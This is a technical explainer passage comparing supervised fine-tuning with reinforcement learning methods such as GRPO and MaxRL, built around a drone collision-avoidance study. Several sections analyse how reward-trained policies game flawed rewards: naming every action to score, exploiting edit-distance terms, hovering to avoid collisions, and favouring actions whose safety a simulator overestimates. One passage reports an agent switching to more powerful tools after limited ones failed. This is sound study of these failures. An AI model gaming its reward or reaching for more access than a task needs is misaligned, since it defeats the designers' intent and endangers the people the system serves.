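Let $a^*$ be the expert's action and $p$ the model's probability of choosing it. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the expected reward is simply $p$. (The drone project's rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant.) Reinforcement learning therefore follows the gradient of $p$, and SFT follows the gradient of $\log p$. By the chain rule,

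$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\;\nabla_\theta\log p .$$

The expected reinforcement learning gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by $p$. In the earlier example, where the label is Decelerate and $p=0.02$, SFT pushes the logits of Accelerate, Hold and Decelerate by (−0.70, −0.28, 0.98). Reinforcement learning pushes them in the same direction by (−0.014, −0.006, 0.020) on average. This is fifty times weaker, the same factor described in the previous section on imitation.

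Dividing by the standard deviation recovers part of the difference. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with large groups maximises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. Multiplying the derivative of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, by $p$ gives a factor of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ on the SFT gradient, which is about 0.14, or one seventh, in the example.

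*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further with MaxRL, which divides by the number of successful samples in the group. As groups grow, its expected gradient approaches that of $\log p$. In a three-way choice with one right answer, this happens because every successful sample is the same action. Averaging over the successes therefore gives the SFT gradient, and sampling only determines whether the model receives it.

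These limits assume large groups. The table shows the factor on the SFT gradient at $p=0.02$, including for groups of four. The second row falls slightly below $p$ because each sample contributes to the mean subtracted from it.

| Method | Factor in large groups | Value at $p=0.02$ | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | no sampling |
| Mean subtracted (Dr. GRPO, drone formula) | $p$ | 0.02 | 0.015 |
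| Also divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| Divided by the number of successes (MaxRL) | 1 | 1 | 0.059 |

For rare actions, groups of four samples are far from the large-group limit. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 samples before GRPO reaches 95% of its large-group update. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same shortfall in MaxRL by moving samples between prompts within a fixed budget.

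A higher learning rate wouldn't solve the problem, because it would leave the ratio between emergency and routine updates unchanged. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.70 in an ordinary situation, SFT pushes that action's logit by 0.30, while it pushes the expert action's logit in the emergency by 0.98, about three times as much. With the mean-subtracted reward, the pushes in large groups are 0.21 for the ordinary situation and 0.02 for the emergency, so the ordinary situation gets about ten times as much. GRPO's division narrows this gap, but it also inflates the push on easy cases, which at $p=0.9$ is three times the SFT push.

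*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested this comparison on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Training with a label-matching reward barely improved the classifier, even with very many samples per image, while ordinary likelihood training improved it steadily. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched likelihood training. ImageNet is a harder test than the drone task because it has a thousand classes and an untrained classifier almost never guesses the right one. The drone task has only three actions, so learning should stall mainly in situations where the pretrained model strongly prefers a wrong action.

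If each situation has one right answer and the model is flexible enough, all these objectives are highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Davis and Recht compare choosing between them to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task. They also point out that sampling until an answer matches the label, and then training on it, is an impractical way to do supervised learning. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, finding it takes fifty attempts on average, even though the program already has the label.

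SFT and reward-based training have different optima when similar situations have different labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar prompts, SFT settled at a probability of 0.015 for Decelerate. If all the other labels are Hold, the average reward for matching the label is highest when the model always chooses Hold, so reward-based training pushes the probability of Decelerate towards zero. This would remove a warning that an engineer could otherwise use to make the drone slow down whenever the probability of Decelerate exceeds some threshold.

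*SanSi* (2026) describes this as training "the answer, not the probability", and corrects it by subtracting the model's stated probability from the reward. With that change, a model that chooses among options reached 71.6% to 71.7% accuracy in three runs, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for supervised training on the same task. Its probabilities were also slightly better calibrated in each run. The gradient comparison predicts such near-equal accuracy when both methods learn from the same labels.

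With a label-matching reward, then, reinforcement learning pursues essentially the same target as SFT with less information per sample. When the model tries Hold and misses, it learns that Hold was wrong, whereas the label would have told it which of the other two actions was right. Any advantage in choosing actions has to come from something the reward knows beyond the label. (Long answers are different. If a model writes out its reasoning before deciding, a reward for the final answer can reinforce reasoning that no label contains. The drone replies have no reasoning and a limit of ten tokens.)

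### Three kinds of reward and how a model can game them

A label-matching reward needs an expert action for every prompt, the same data that SFT needs. The choice of action is hard to game, because a model scores only by doing what the expert did, including the expert's mistakes. The loopholes are in the code that compares the reply with the expert's action. When testing their models, Sharifi and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right action word. If a reward used the same criterion, a model could score every time by naming all three actions.

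The drone project's second reward term has a more serious flaw. It measures how closely a whole reply resembles the reference reply by counting the single-letter edits needed to make them match. Suppose the label is Decelerate and the model samples Hold three times and Accelerate once. All four samples are wrong, so their action rewards are equal, but "Accelerate" is only two edits from "Decelerate" and "Hold" is nine. In the simplest version of the formula, the similarity is 0.95 for the reply with Accelerate and 0.76 for the replies with Hold. If the wording term has a weight of 1, Accelerate has an advantage of +0.14, and training makes it more likely in a situation where the expert slows down. A different positive weight would change only the size of this effect.

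A correct sample in the group outweighs this effect, but when Decelerate has a probability of 0.02, about 92% of groups of four contain no correct sample. Scoring only the fixed opening phrase would remove the flaw.

A rule-checking reward needs written rules, a description of the situation and a way to check whether a candidate satisfies the rules. Dagda and colleagues used a neural network to describe the scene and a logic program to decide which rules applied. Each applicable rule scores 1 if the candidate satisfies it and −1 if not, and the reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied. This reward can rank a candidate above the expert's own action. If the expert drives too fast on ice, a slower candidate scores higher, and SFT cannot learn that from the expert's actions.

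Such a reward is only as good as its rules. The car project's rules set a maximum speed, a minimum following distance and a duty to slow down for people with priority. A parked car satisfies all of them, and the reward includes nothing for finishing the journey. The penalty for departing from the expert's controls discourages the model from stopping. If the expert applies 60% throttle, applying none carries a penalty of 0.36, compared with 2.05 for breaking the only applicable rule. The smaller penalty therefore discourages needless stops without preventing necessary ones. This balance is sensible, although the Dr. GRPO version did brake more often than the other two. The rules also count equally, so failing to slow down for a pedestrian is penalised no more than following another car too closely.

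An outcome reward requires a simulator or real experience to show what happens after the action. It can capture things that neither the expert nor the rules anticipated, but it is also the easiest reward to satisfy in unintended ways, because the designer has to specify everything that matters about the result.

A reward that measures only the distance to the drone ahead ten seconds later teaches the policy to stop and hover in the lane. Suppose two drones are flying along a lane at 20 metres per second, 600 metres apart, and the rear drone can speed up or slow down by 1.71 metres per second each second, as the faster type in the drone project can. After ten seconds, the gap is about 515 metres if the rear drone accelerates, 600 if it holds its speed and 685 if it decelerates. In a group of Accelerate, Hold, Hold and Decelerate, the advantages before division are −85, 0, 0 and 85. Decelerate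 also ranks highest at the next decision and the one after that, and both drone types have a minimum speed of zero.

The drone behind must then stop or collide. If all the drones have the same policy, it stops too, as does every drone behind it, and the fleet avoids collisions but delivers nothing. A reward that only penalised collisions would have the same problem, since a stationary fleet would get a perfect score. Adding a reward for progress gets the drones moving, but the designer must then decide how many metres of separation a second of delay is worth. If that number is wrong, the drones will either block the lane or fly too close together.

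Outcomes also depend on luck and on other traffic. A drone that cuts across a junction gets the full reward if the crossing drone happens to be late. A policy trained among simulated drones that always give way may learn to rely on other drones giving way.

### When checking is easier than producing

The gradient comparison favours imitation, yet developers of the strongest language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why it helps, focusing on learning from human preferences. *Offline* training, such as DPO, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs. *Online* training first fits a reward model to the same pairs, then uses it to score new samples from the policy. Online training can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on the original pairs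 and the new samples contain no human judgements.

They first show that online and offline training produce the same policy, for any amount of data, if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum of each objective. A similar result holds for training with a reference model if we also assume that the available policies include the best one.

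Another theorem concerns imitation and doesn't need the assumption about matching sets. It shows that a simple form of SPIN, a method that treats the expert's answer as preferred and the model's own sample as rejected, has the same gradient as SFT on average. The model's own samples have no effect on average because they all effectively receive the same reward.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on summarisation models, and it failed. They used DPO as the optimiser for both routes, so only the training data differed. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. GPT-4o, as judge, consistently preferred the online models. In one set of runs, their win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data.

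The results weakened several explanations for why online training helps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training still helped when all the preference data came from a single model, so a wider range of data for the reward model can't be the whole reason. Reward models judged unfamiliar summaries better than DPO policies did, but they also judged familiar ones better, which left the cause unexplained.

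The one explanation not ruled out is a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, a good checker is simpler than a good producer, and neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Online training first learns a simple checker and then considers only policies that are optimal for simple checkers, whereas offline training has to search among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy.

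The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage disappears when checking is as hard as producing, and two experiments tested this. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Predicting that score essentially requires knowing the reference summary, and a model with that knowledge could write the summary itself. Online training did not improve the score, but another round of offline training raised it slightly, so the models could still improve.

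These are two null results on one kind of task, and the two-word models may have had little room to improve. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to falsify the hypothesis. More recent work also suggests that unequal data explains part of some reported gaps. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT generalised about as well as reinforcement learning when it had as many sampled answers to train on.

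The drone task resembles both of the cases where the online advantage disappeared. It requires a single short decision, and the reward compares the reply with a reference. Anyone who can check whether Decelerate is right can find the right answer by checking each of the three actions. The expert can also label as many situations as the developers want, and the hypothesis predicts no gap when data are unlimited. If the hypothesis is right, GRPO with a label-matching reward should not beat SFT at choosing among the three actions.

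Sampling would be unnecessary here even with a better reward. If a simulator or a rule checker can score all three actions, a program can pick the best one and use it as an SFT label. It can also compute the optimal policy under a KL penalty by multiplying each of the reference model's three probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaling them to sum to 1, and then train the model to match the result. Sampling becomes useful when there are too many possible answers to score. Continuous throttle and steering have infinitely many, and a drone that makes ten three-way decisions in a row has 59,049 possible sequences. Checking whether a sequence leads to a collision takes one run of the simulator, while finding a good sequence may take many. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect online training to gain more on tasks that require longer planning.

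## Exploration and the actions that sampling can discover

In SFT, the model never tries its own actions, so training can't show that an action missing from the expert's log would have worked better. Reward-based training can, but only for actions the model samples, so a good action that the model almost never samples is almost never rewarded.

### What four samples can find

If the model gives the right action a probability of $p$ and draws $K$ independent samples, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^K$. In the running example, the right action is Decelerate, which has a probability of 0.02. With four samples per prompt, as in the drone project, the chance is $1-0.98^4\approx 0.08$, so the model needs about 13 groups of four samples on average to find the right action once. At a probability of 0.0001, it would need about 2,500 groups, whereas SFT supplies the right action in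 every training example.

Sampling settings can rule out an action. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) trained models on mathematics using top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. This setting keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%. In the drone example, Accelerate and Hold add up to 98%, so the model would never sample Decelerate.

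### Groups that teach nothing

With right-or-wrong rewards, if all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the group affects training only through any KL penalty. If each of the $K$ answers is independently right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^K+(1-p)^K$.

| Model's accuracy | Unanimous groups of 4 | Unanimous groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
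| 2% | 92% | 72% |
| 27% (the pretrained drone model) | 29% | under 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |

These figures assume that the samples are independent and that every prompt is equally difficult. Unequal difficulty raises the share of unanimous groups. A model with 27% accuracy might succeed 52% of the time on half of its prompts and 2% of the time on the other half. About 52% of its groups of four would then be unanimous, compared with 29% if all prompts were equally hard.

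The effect is large in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 39% of its answers were right. If all the problems had been equally difficult, about 16% of groups of four answers would have been all right or all wrong, but 62% were. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts at 34% of the problems and succeeded in all eight at another 17%.

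A group in which every sampled action is right wastes only computing time, but a group in which every action is wrong leaves a mistake uncorrected. The mistake isn't always permanent, because the model uses the same weights in every situation, so learning in one can raise the probability of the right action in another. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from identical to mixed rewards during training.

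### Remedies and their costs

Larger groups are the simplest remedy. With 64 samples instead of four, the chance of finding Decelerate at least once rises from 8% to 73%, but sampling takes 16 times as much compute. The returns diminish when many prompts are very easy or very hard. In Koyluoglu's runs, groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 were unanimous 62%, 48%, 37% and 31% of the time.

A higher sampling *temperature* makes improbable actions more likely by dividing the logits by a number greater than 1. At a temperature of 2, the probability of Decelerate rises from 0.02 to 0.09, and the chance of finding it in four samples rises to about 33%. In longer answers, the same change makes every improbable token more likely, including nonsensical ones.

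Developers can also filter the prompts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's own method sorts prompts by how often the untrained model solved them, and keeps an estimate for each category of how much the rewards in a group will vary. It then chooses prompts mostly from the categories with the highest estimates, before generating any answers. The comparison used eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt:

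| Choice of prompts | Accuracy after training | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 64 |
| Drop prompts solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 before training | 41.2% | 64 |
| Koyluoglu's method | 42.3% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 137 |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Across ten ways of dividing the samples between prompts and answers, the model solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts with Koyluoglu's method, compared with 14.2% with random choice. It solved 75.0% of problems at least once with the method and 75.5% with random choice. The method made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but didn't help it discover new solutions.

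Filtering is especially dangerous for safety-critical policies. If the model gives Decelerate a probability of 0.02 in an emergency, it will fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time. A filter that drops prompts on which every attempt fails would remove most of these emergencies from training, although they most need correcting.

Partial rewards keep these prompts useful by distinguishing between wrong answers. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a second reward for variety, so a group can still have unequal rewards when all its answers are equally accurate. But the second reward alone then determines what the model learns from that group. The drone project's wording term had this effect, and it favoured Accelerate when the right answer was Decelerate. A better partial reward for drones would rank wrong actions by danger, for example by giving Hold a higher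 reward than Accelerate when the drone should slow down.

If the right answer is known, the most direct remedy is to train on it. *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to any group in which every sample is wrong and gives it a positive advantage. Other methods use SFT on prompts that the model always fails, according to Yu and colleagues' survey of SFT for reasoning models. Both approaches return to imitation where sampling fails. They need an expert's answer, so they cannot find an action that the expert doesn't know.

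### Loss of variety during training

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\ln\pi(a\mid x).$$

For probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.68 nats, and the maximum for three actions is 1.10. Rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them. The model then samples alternatives less often, so they have fewer chances to be rewarded. Researchers call this *entropy collapse* when it happens too early. Suppose that training on ordinary traffic changes the probabilities in the emergency to 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005. The entropy falls to 0.21 nats, and the chance of finding Decelerate in four samples falls from 8% to 2%.

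*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. Some earlier results suggested that better performance required losing entropy. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives the empirical formula $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, with positive constants $a$ and $b$. Under this formula, the reward $R$ rises as the entropy $H$ falls and cannot exceed $b-a$.

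Later experiments show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Jin, Gao and colleagues (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025) trained a mathematics model with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy collapsed and accuracy on a competition test soon levelled off. With the bonus, accuracy kept rising and overtook that of ordinary GRPO. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 also prevented collapse. The higher limit lets an action with a probability of 0.02 reach 0.0256 before clipping takes effect, instead of 0.024, so rare successful actions can gain slightly more probability from each batch.

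Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. The effect was worse when entropy fell further. For a drone, this would make the model's probabilities less useful as a warning that it might be choosing the wrong action.

Entropy is still a poor measure of performance. Yu, Li and Wu compared six training algorithms on two sizes of model and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its larger model solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems on the first try, about the same as with GRPO. It did worse when the models had 64 attempts at each problem, solving 90% at least once compared with 93% for GRPO. Every trained model they could measure also used fewer correct strategies, with between 84% and 99.9% of the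 original range. They trained each combination of algorithm and model size only once, so small differences between algorithms may be due to chance.

In one of their runs, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the answers grew to the length limit and the model stopped stating a final result. Nearly every sample was then wrong, so most groups contained only wrong answers and provided little training signal for the model to recover.

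When each situation has one right action, a fully trained drone policy should be nearly certain, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. It is harmful when the model becomes certain of a wrong action before it has sampled the right one. An average over mostly ordinary situations would hide this, so developers could track entropy separately in emergencies. *Long-MDR* (2026) treats a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. Training then restarts from an earlier checkpoint, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

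### Exploration while the policy is running

A policy may also need to explore while it is in use to find out which actions work. Researchers study this with *multi-armed bandits*, games in which each of several buttons has an unknown average payoff. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemma 2 models 50 turns at such games. On each turn, the model saw its earlier choices and rewards, wrote brief reasoning and picked a button.

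With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of them on average, and the 9-billion and 27-billion models tried 65%. After the first ten turns, the models tried almost no new buttons and kept choosing the best one they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25% of the buttons. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if the reward was low.

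Schmied and colleagues tested knowledge separately from action by asking the largest model to apply UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), a standard algorithm that favours buttons with high payoffs or few trials. The model had to calculate each button's score, then act on it. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. But in 58% of all decisions, it reasoned correctly and then chose the best button it had already tried instead of the right one. It both reasoned correctly and chose the right button in only about 21%. The researchers call this the *knowing–doing gap*, which safety testers would miss if they examined only the model's reasoning.

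The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models with rewards from the game and a penalty for invalid replies. Both models lost less reward to poor choices. The 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of the buttons fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than at the start. Awarding an extra point for trying each new button had a larger effect, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. The models also chose much better when the researchers made them try every button at the start, which suggests that their main weakness was gathering information rather than using it.

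Reward-based training also worked in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the next situation. The 2-billion-parameter model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0, the value of a draw, against a strong search program. Good results required a prompt that listed the legal moves.

Imitation did better than training on rewards in the bandit games, which is the most important result for this comparison. SFT on 32,000 games played by UCB produced a model about as good as UCB, with or without written reasoning, while models trained on rewards still explored too little. A model can therefore learn to explore by imitation if the expert explores. The drone project's rule-based expert never tries an action to see what happens, so copying it does not teach exploration.

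### Warm starts

The SFT in a warm start makes good answers more likely before sampling begins. If it raises the probability of the right action from 0.02 to 0.30, the share of four-sample groups that include that action at least once rises from 8% to 76%. SFT also teaches the reply format, without which a scoring program might mark every sample as wrong.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, saw the problem when training agents to use the least powerful software tool that can do a job. With GRPO alone, the reward fell almost to zero, but with SFT first, training was stable. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in a Llama model that generates business process diagrams. Skipping SFT lowered the score for following the diagram language's rules by 0.26 points. The simplicity score fell much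 less, because the model could produce simple diagrams without learning the rules.

Whether a model needs a warm start depends on how often it already succeeds. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT as essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or can't sample enough good answers. At 27% accuracy, about 71% of groups of four answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones if all prompts were equally hard. Training on a three-way choice is therefore unlikely to stall everywhere, but it can stall in emergencies where the model rarely samples the right action.

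Work on mathematics and other reasoning tasks generally favours a short warm start. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites two studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones. The reward-based stage can also be short if it follows a strong SFT stage. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 50 reward-based steps gave most of the gain that 500 gave. On tests similar to the training data, this shorter schedule still beat two methods that mix expert answers with the model's own samples, and it matched them on other tests. According to the survey, bugs in training software had exaggerated some earlier gains from mixing.

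A warm start from SFT can also hurt later reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models with higher scores after SFT could end up significantly worse after identical reward-based training. The proposed explanation is that the SFT answers often differ from those the model later samples itself. Loss of variety in the model's answers is another possible cause. *PriFT* (2026) tested the method of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, which multiplies each token's loss by its probability. Models trained this way did better at first than those trained with ordinary SFT but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially when given 16 attempts at each problem. The survey also cites work on models that reason about images, in which SFT helped later training mainly when the original model was weak and could harm a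 strong one.

Accuracy after SFT is therefore an unreliable guide to when to stop. According to the survey, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) instead recommends measuring the loss on held-out data and *pass@k*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, with a large $k$. Pass@k shows whether sampling can still find the right answer. For a three-way choice, developers can read the probability of the expert's action in each emergency directly from the model, without sampling.

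A long warm start also leaves the policy less to learn from the reward. If a drone policy already agrees with the expert 95% of the time, at least 81% of its groups of four samples will be unanimous, and nearly all of those will match the expert.

### Turning failures into preference pairs

ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimisation), introduced in *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), was an early method of learning from an agent's own mistakes. The researchers first trained a Llama 2 model by SFT on expert runs of simulated online shopping, science experiments and household chores. The agent then attempted each training task once. Whenever its reward differed from the expert's, the researchers paired the two runs and labelled the higher-reward run as preferred. They trained the agent on these pairs with DPO, and could then repeat the process with the improved agent.

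ETO avoids the problem of all-wrong groups because the expert's run provides a success even when the agent never finds one. It raised the average reward on unfamiliar science tasks from 53.0 to 65.0, and on unfamiliar household tasks from 67.2 to 72.4. Adding only the agent's successful runs to the SFT data brought much smaller gains, or none, so the comparison with failures seems to matter. PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 29.1 on the unfamiliar household tasks, far below SFT. Those tasks gave a reward only for complete success, and Song and colleagues attribute PPO's low score to unstable training.

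However, ETO learns mostly from its expert. If the expert's run and the agent's run both complete the task, the method discards the pair, even if the agent found a better way. The agent's run can be the preferred one only where the expert's run scored lower.

Later methods use failures in other ways. RIFT, described in the survey by Yu and colleagues, gives every correct answer the same positive reward and every wrong answer the same negative one, so it doesn't need paired answers. Koyluoglu describes two methods that return to online reinforcement learning but choose tasks more carefully. WebRL trains web agents on tasks of intermediate estimated difficulty. MobileRL trains agents to operate phones and eventually removes tasks they keep failing. Removing tasks saves computing time, but for a drone or a car it could again remove the most dangerous situations from training.

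### Exploring without causing harm

GRPO for physical actions needs a simulator or a program that scores actions without executing them, because a real drone can take only one action from a given starting point and can't go back to try the others. In a simulator, four actions can be tested from the same starting point, and a simulated crash does no damage.

Methods that encourage exploration also make dangerous actions more common. Suppose a policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the last would cause a collision. Sampling at a temperature of 2 raises the dangerous action's probability to 0.024, or about one decision in 41. This rate may be useful during simulated training, but it would be unacceptable in flight. The bonus for untried buttons in the bandit games has the same problem, because a drone should not accelerate towards another drone to find out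 the result.

Software agents already explore unsafely in some tests. Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated tasks, each of which could be done with any of three limited tools or three more powerful ones. They made the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one after trying a single limited tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35. The agent still had a safer option left when it switched, although trying something else after a failure is often sensible.

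Simulators add another risk, because reward-based training can favour actions whose safety the simulator overestimates. Suppose that four manoeuvres are equally safe, but the simulator's estimate of the closest distance between two drones has a fixed error for each manoeuvre. If these errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the simulator overestimates the distance for the safest-looking manoeuvre by about 10 metres on average. With 64 manoeuvres, the average overestimate is about 23 metres. Wider exploration therefore finds more actions that only appear safe, and training makes them more likely.

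Imitation is less exposed to this risk because the expert doesn't choose actions by their simulated score. Some risk remains, since the situations in which the expert is recorded still come from the simulator. Developers can reduce the risk by testing a trained policy in a second simulator built on different assumptions, where an action that exploits an error in the first simulator is less likely to succeed.

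## A direct comparison on drone collision avoidance

From the arguments so far, we should expect GRPO to learn more slowly than SFT when the reward only checks the expert's label and the model draws four samples per prompt. Sharifi and colleagues ran almost exactly that experiment in a March 2026 paper. They trained the same language model on the same drone decisions with each method, then flew both versions in simulated traffic. SFT was clearly better at single decisions and probably safer in flight. The result is weaker evidence about reward-based training in general, because of what the reward measured and GRPO's starting point.

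### The experiment and its results

Both methods started from Qwen-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Sharifi and colleagues chose it because they expected its quantitative reasoning to help with distances and speeds. Both methods trained LoRA adapters of the same size for one pass through the roughly 38,000 labelled situations from the BlueSky simulator. SFT took about 6 hours and GRPO about 14, because in GRPO the model had to write four candidate replies to every prompt.

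The open-loop test used held-out situations and counted a reply as correct if it contained the expert's action. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | SFT | GRPO | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88 | 53 | 27 |
| Precision | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Recall | 66 | 40 | 20 |
| F1 score | 69 | 50 | 31 |

Sampling noise can't explain the gap in accuracy. Even with only 100 test cases, a 35-point difference would be nearly six standard errors.

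For the closed-loop test, the researchers built three traffic scenarios, each with five or six routes and five drones per route. The drones started at random times. The language model flew ten of them, and the rest followed the expert's rules. The table gives near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode, first between two LLM drones and then between an LLM drone and a rule-based one. The success rate is the fraction of LLM drones that finished without an NMAC. Each figure is a mean over ten episodes, plus or minus the standard deviation.

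| Scenario | Model | LLM–LLM | LLM–rule | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 3.5 ± 1.1 | 0.12 ± 0.38 |
| A | SFT | 0.7 ± 0.7 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.77 ± 0.29 |
| A | GRPO | 1.1 ± 0.7 | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.57 ± 0.31 |
| B | Base | 1.8 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 0.9 | 3.4 ± 1.1 | 0.20 ± 0.56 |
| B | SFT | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 1.2 | 0.62 ± 0.36 |
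| B | GRPO | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 0.27 ± 0.22 |
| C | Base | 2.5 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 1.2 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 0.05 ± 0.58 |
| C | SFT | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 0.7 | 0.52 ± 0.37 |
| C | GRPO | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.8 | 0.42 ± 0.29 |

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that, for this task, the expert's labels are a stronger learning signal than comparisons between sampled answers. They also see a trade-off with GRPO. It had the fewest NMACs between LLM drones in scenario C, which they take as a sign of better coordination in dense traffic, but it did worse than SFT around rule-based drones. They suspect that GRPO would have done better if they had had memory for more than four samples per prompt.

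Even the better policy is far from usable. In scenario C, about half of the SFT drones failed to finish without an NMAC.

### What GRPO was rewarding

The paper's method section describes a reward that gives higher scores to actions that maintain separation, respect right of way and favour cautious manoeuvres. However, the reward that the researchers implemented uses only the match with the expert's label and the similarity of wording. It does not measure the distance between drones or check right of way. The experiment therefore compared two ways of learning the same labels, and did not test whether a reward for safe separation works better than imitation.

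*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, suggests that the difference matters. It used the same rules as a baseline over the same Texas suburb, but trained small neural networks with PPO instead of a language model, letting the drones fly and penalising them for coming too close. A drone lost one point for an NMAC, defined as a distance of less than 100 metres, and both drones were removed from the simulation. Distances from 100 to 500 metres brought smaller penalties.

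With 20 drones and two types of aircraft, fleets flown by the rules averaged 0.77 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode, and fleets flown by the trained networks averaged 0.22. When all the drones were of the stronger type, the figures were 0.53 and 0.30. These results come from five training runs and 300 test episodes. Missions flown by the trained networks took 23% to 49% longer on average than those flown by the rules.

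The expert in the language-model study is unsafe in dense traffic. A policy can outperform it by learning from the actual separation between aircraft, but training only to match the expert's labels doesn't reward a policy for doing so. The traffic in the two projects differed too much to compare their near mid-air collision (NMAC) rates directly, and the small networks also had the advantage of training on situations their own actions had produced.

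### Unequal starting points

GRPO started from the base model, without a warm start, so it had to learn the reply format as well as the decisions. The format seems to have been a large part of the problem. The base model's 27% accuracy is lower than the 33% that random guessing would average if the model named one action in every reply. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Autonomous Tactical Deconfliction*, a poster about the project, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) report that the base model gave "unreasonable answers" when they limited replies to about 50 tokens. The limit in the main experiments was ten tokens, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning would have run out of space before naming an action.

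SFT supplies the fixed opening phrase in every training example, whereas GRPO can reinforce it only after the model has produced something close to it. Some of SFT's 35-point lead may therefore come from formatting replies correctly rather than from better judgement about traffic. Where the base model rarely produced the right action, GRPO's groups of four samples would also often have contained no correct one.

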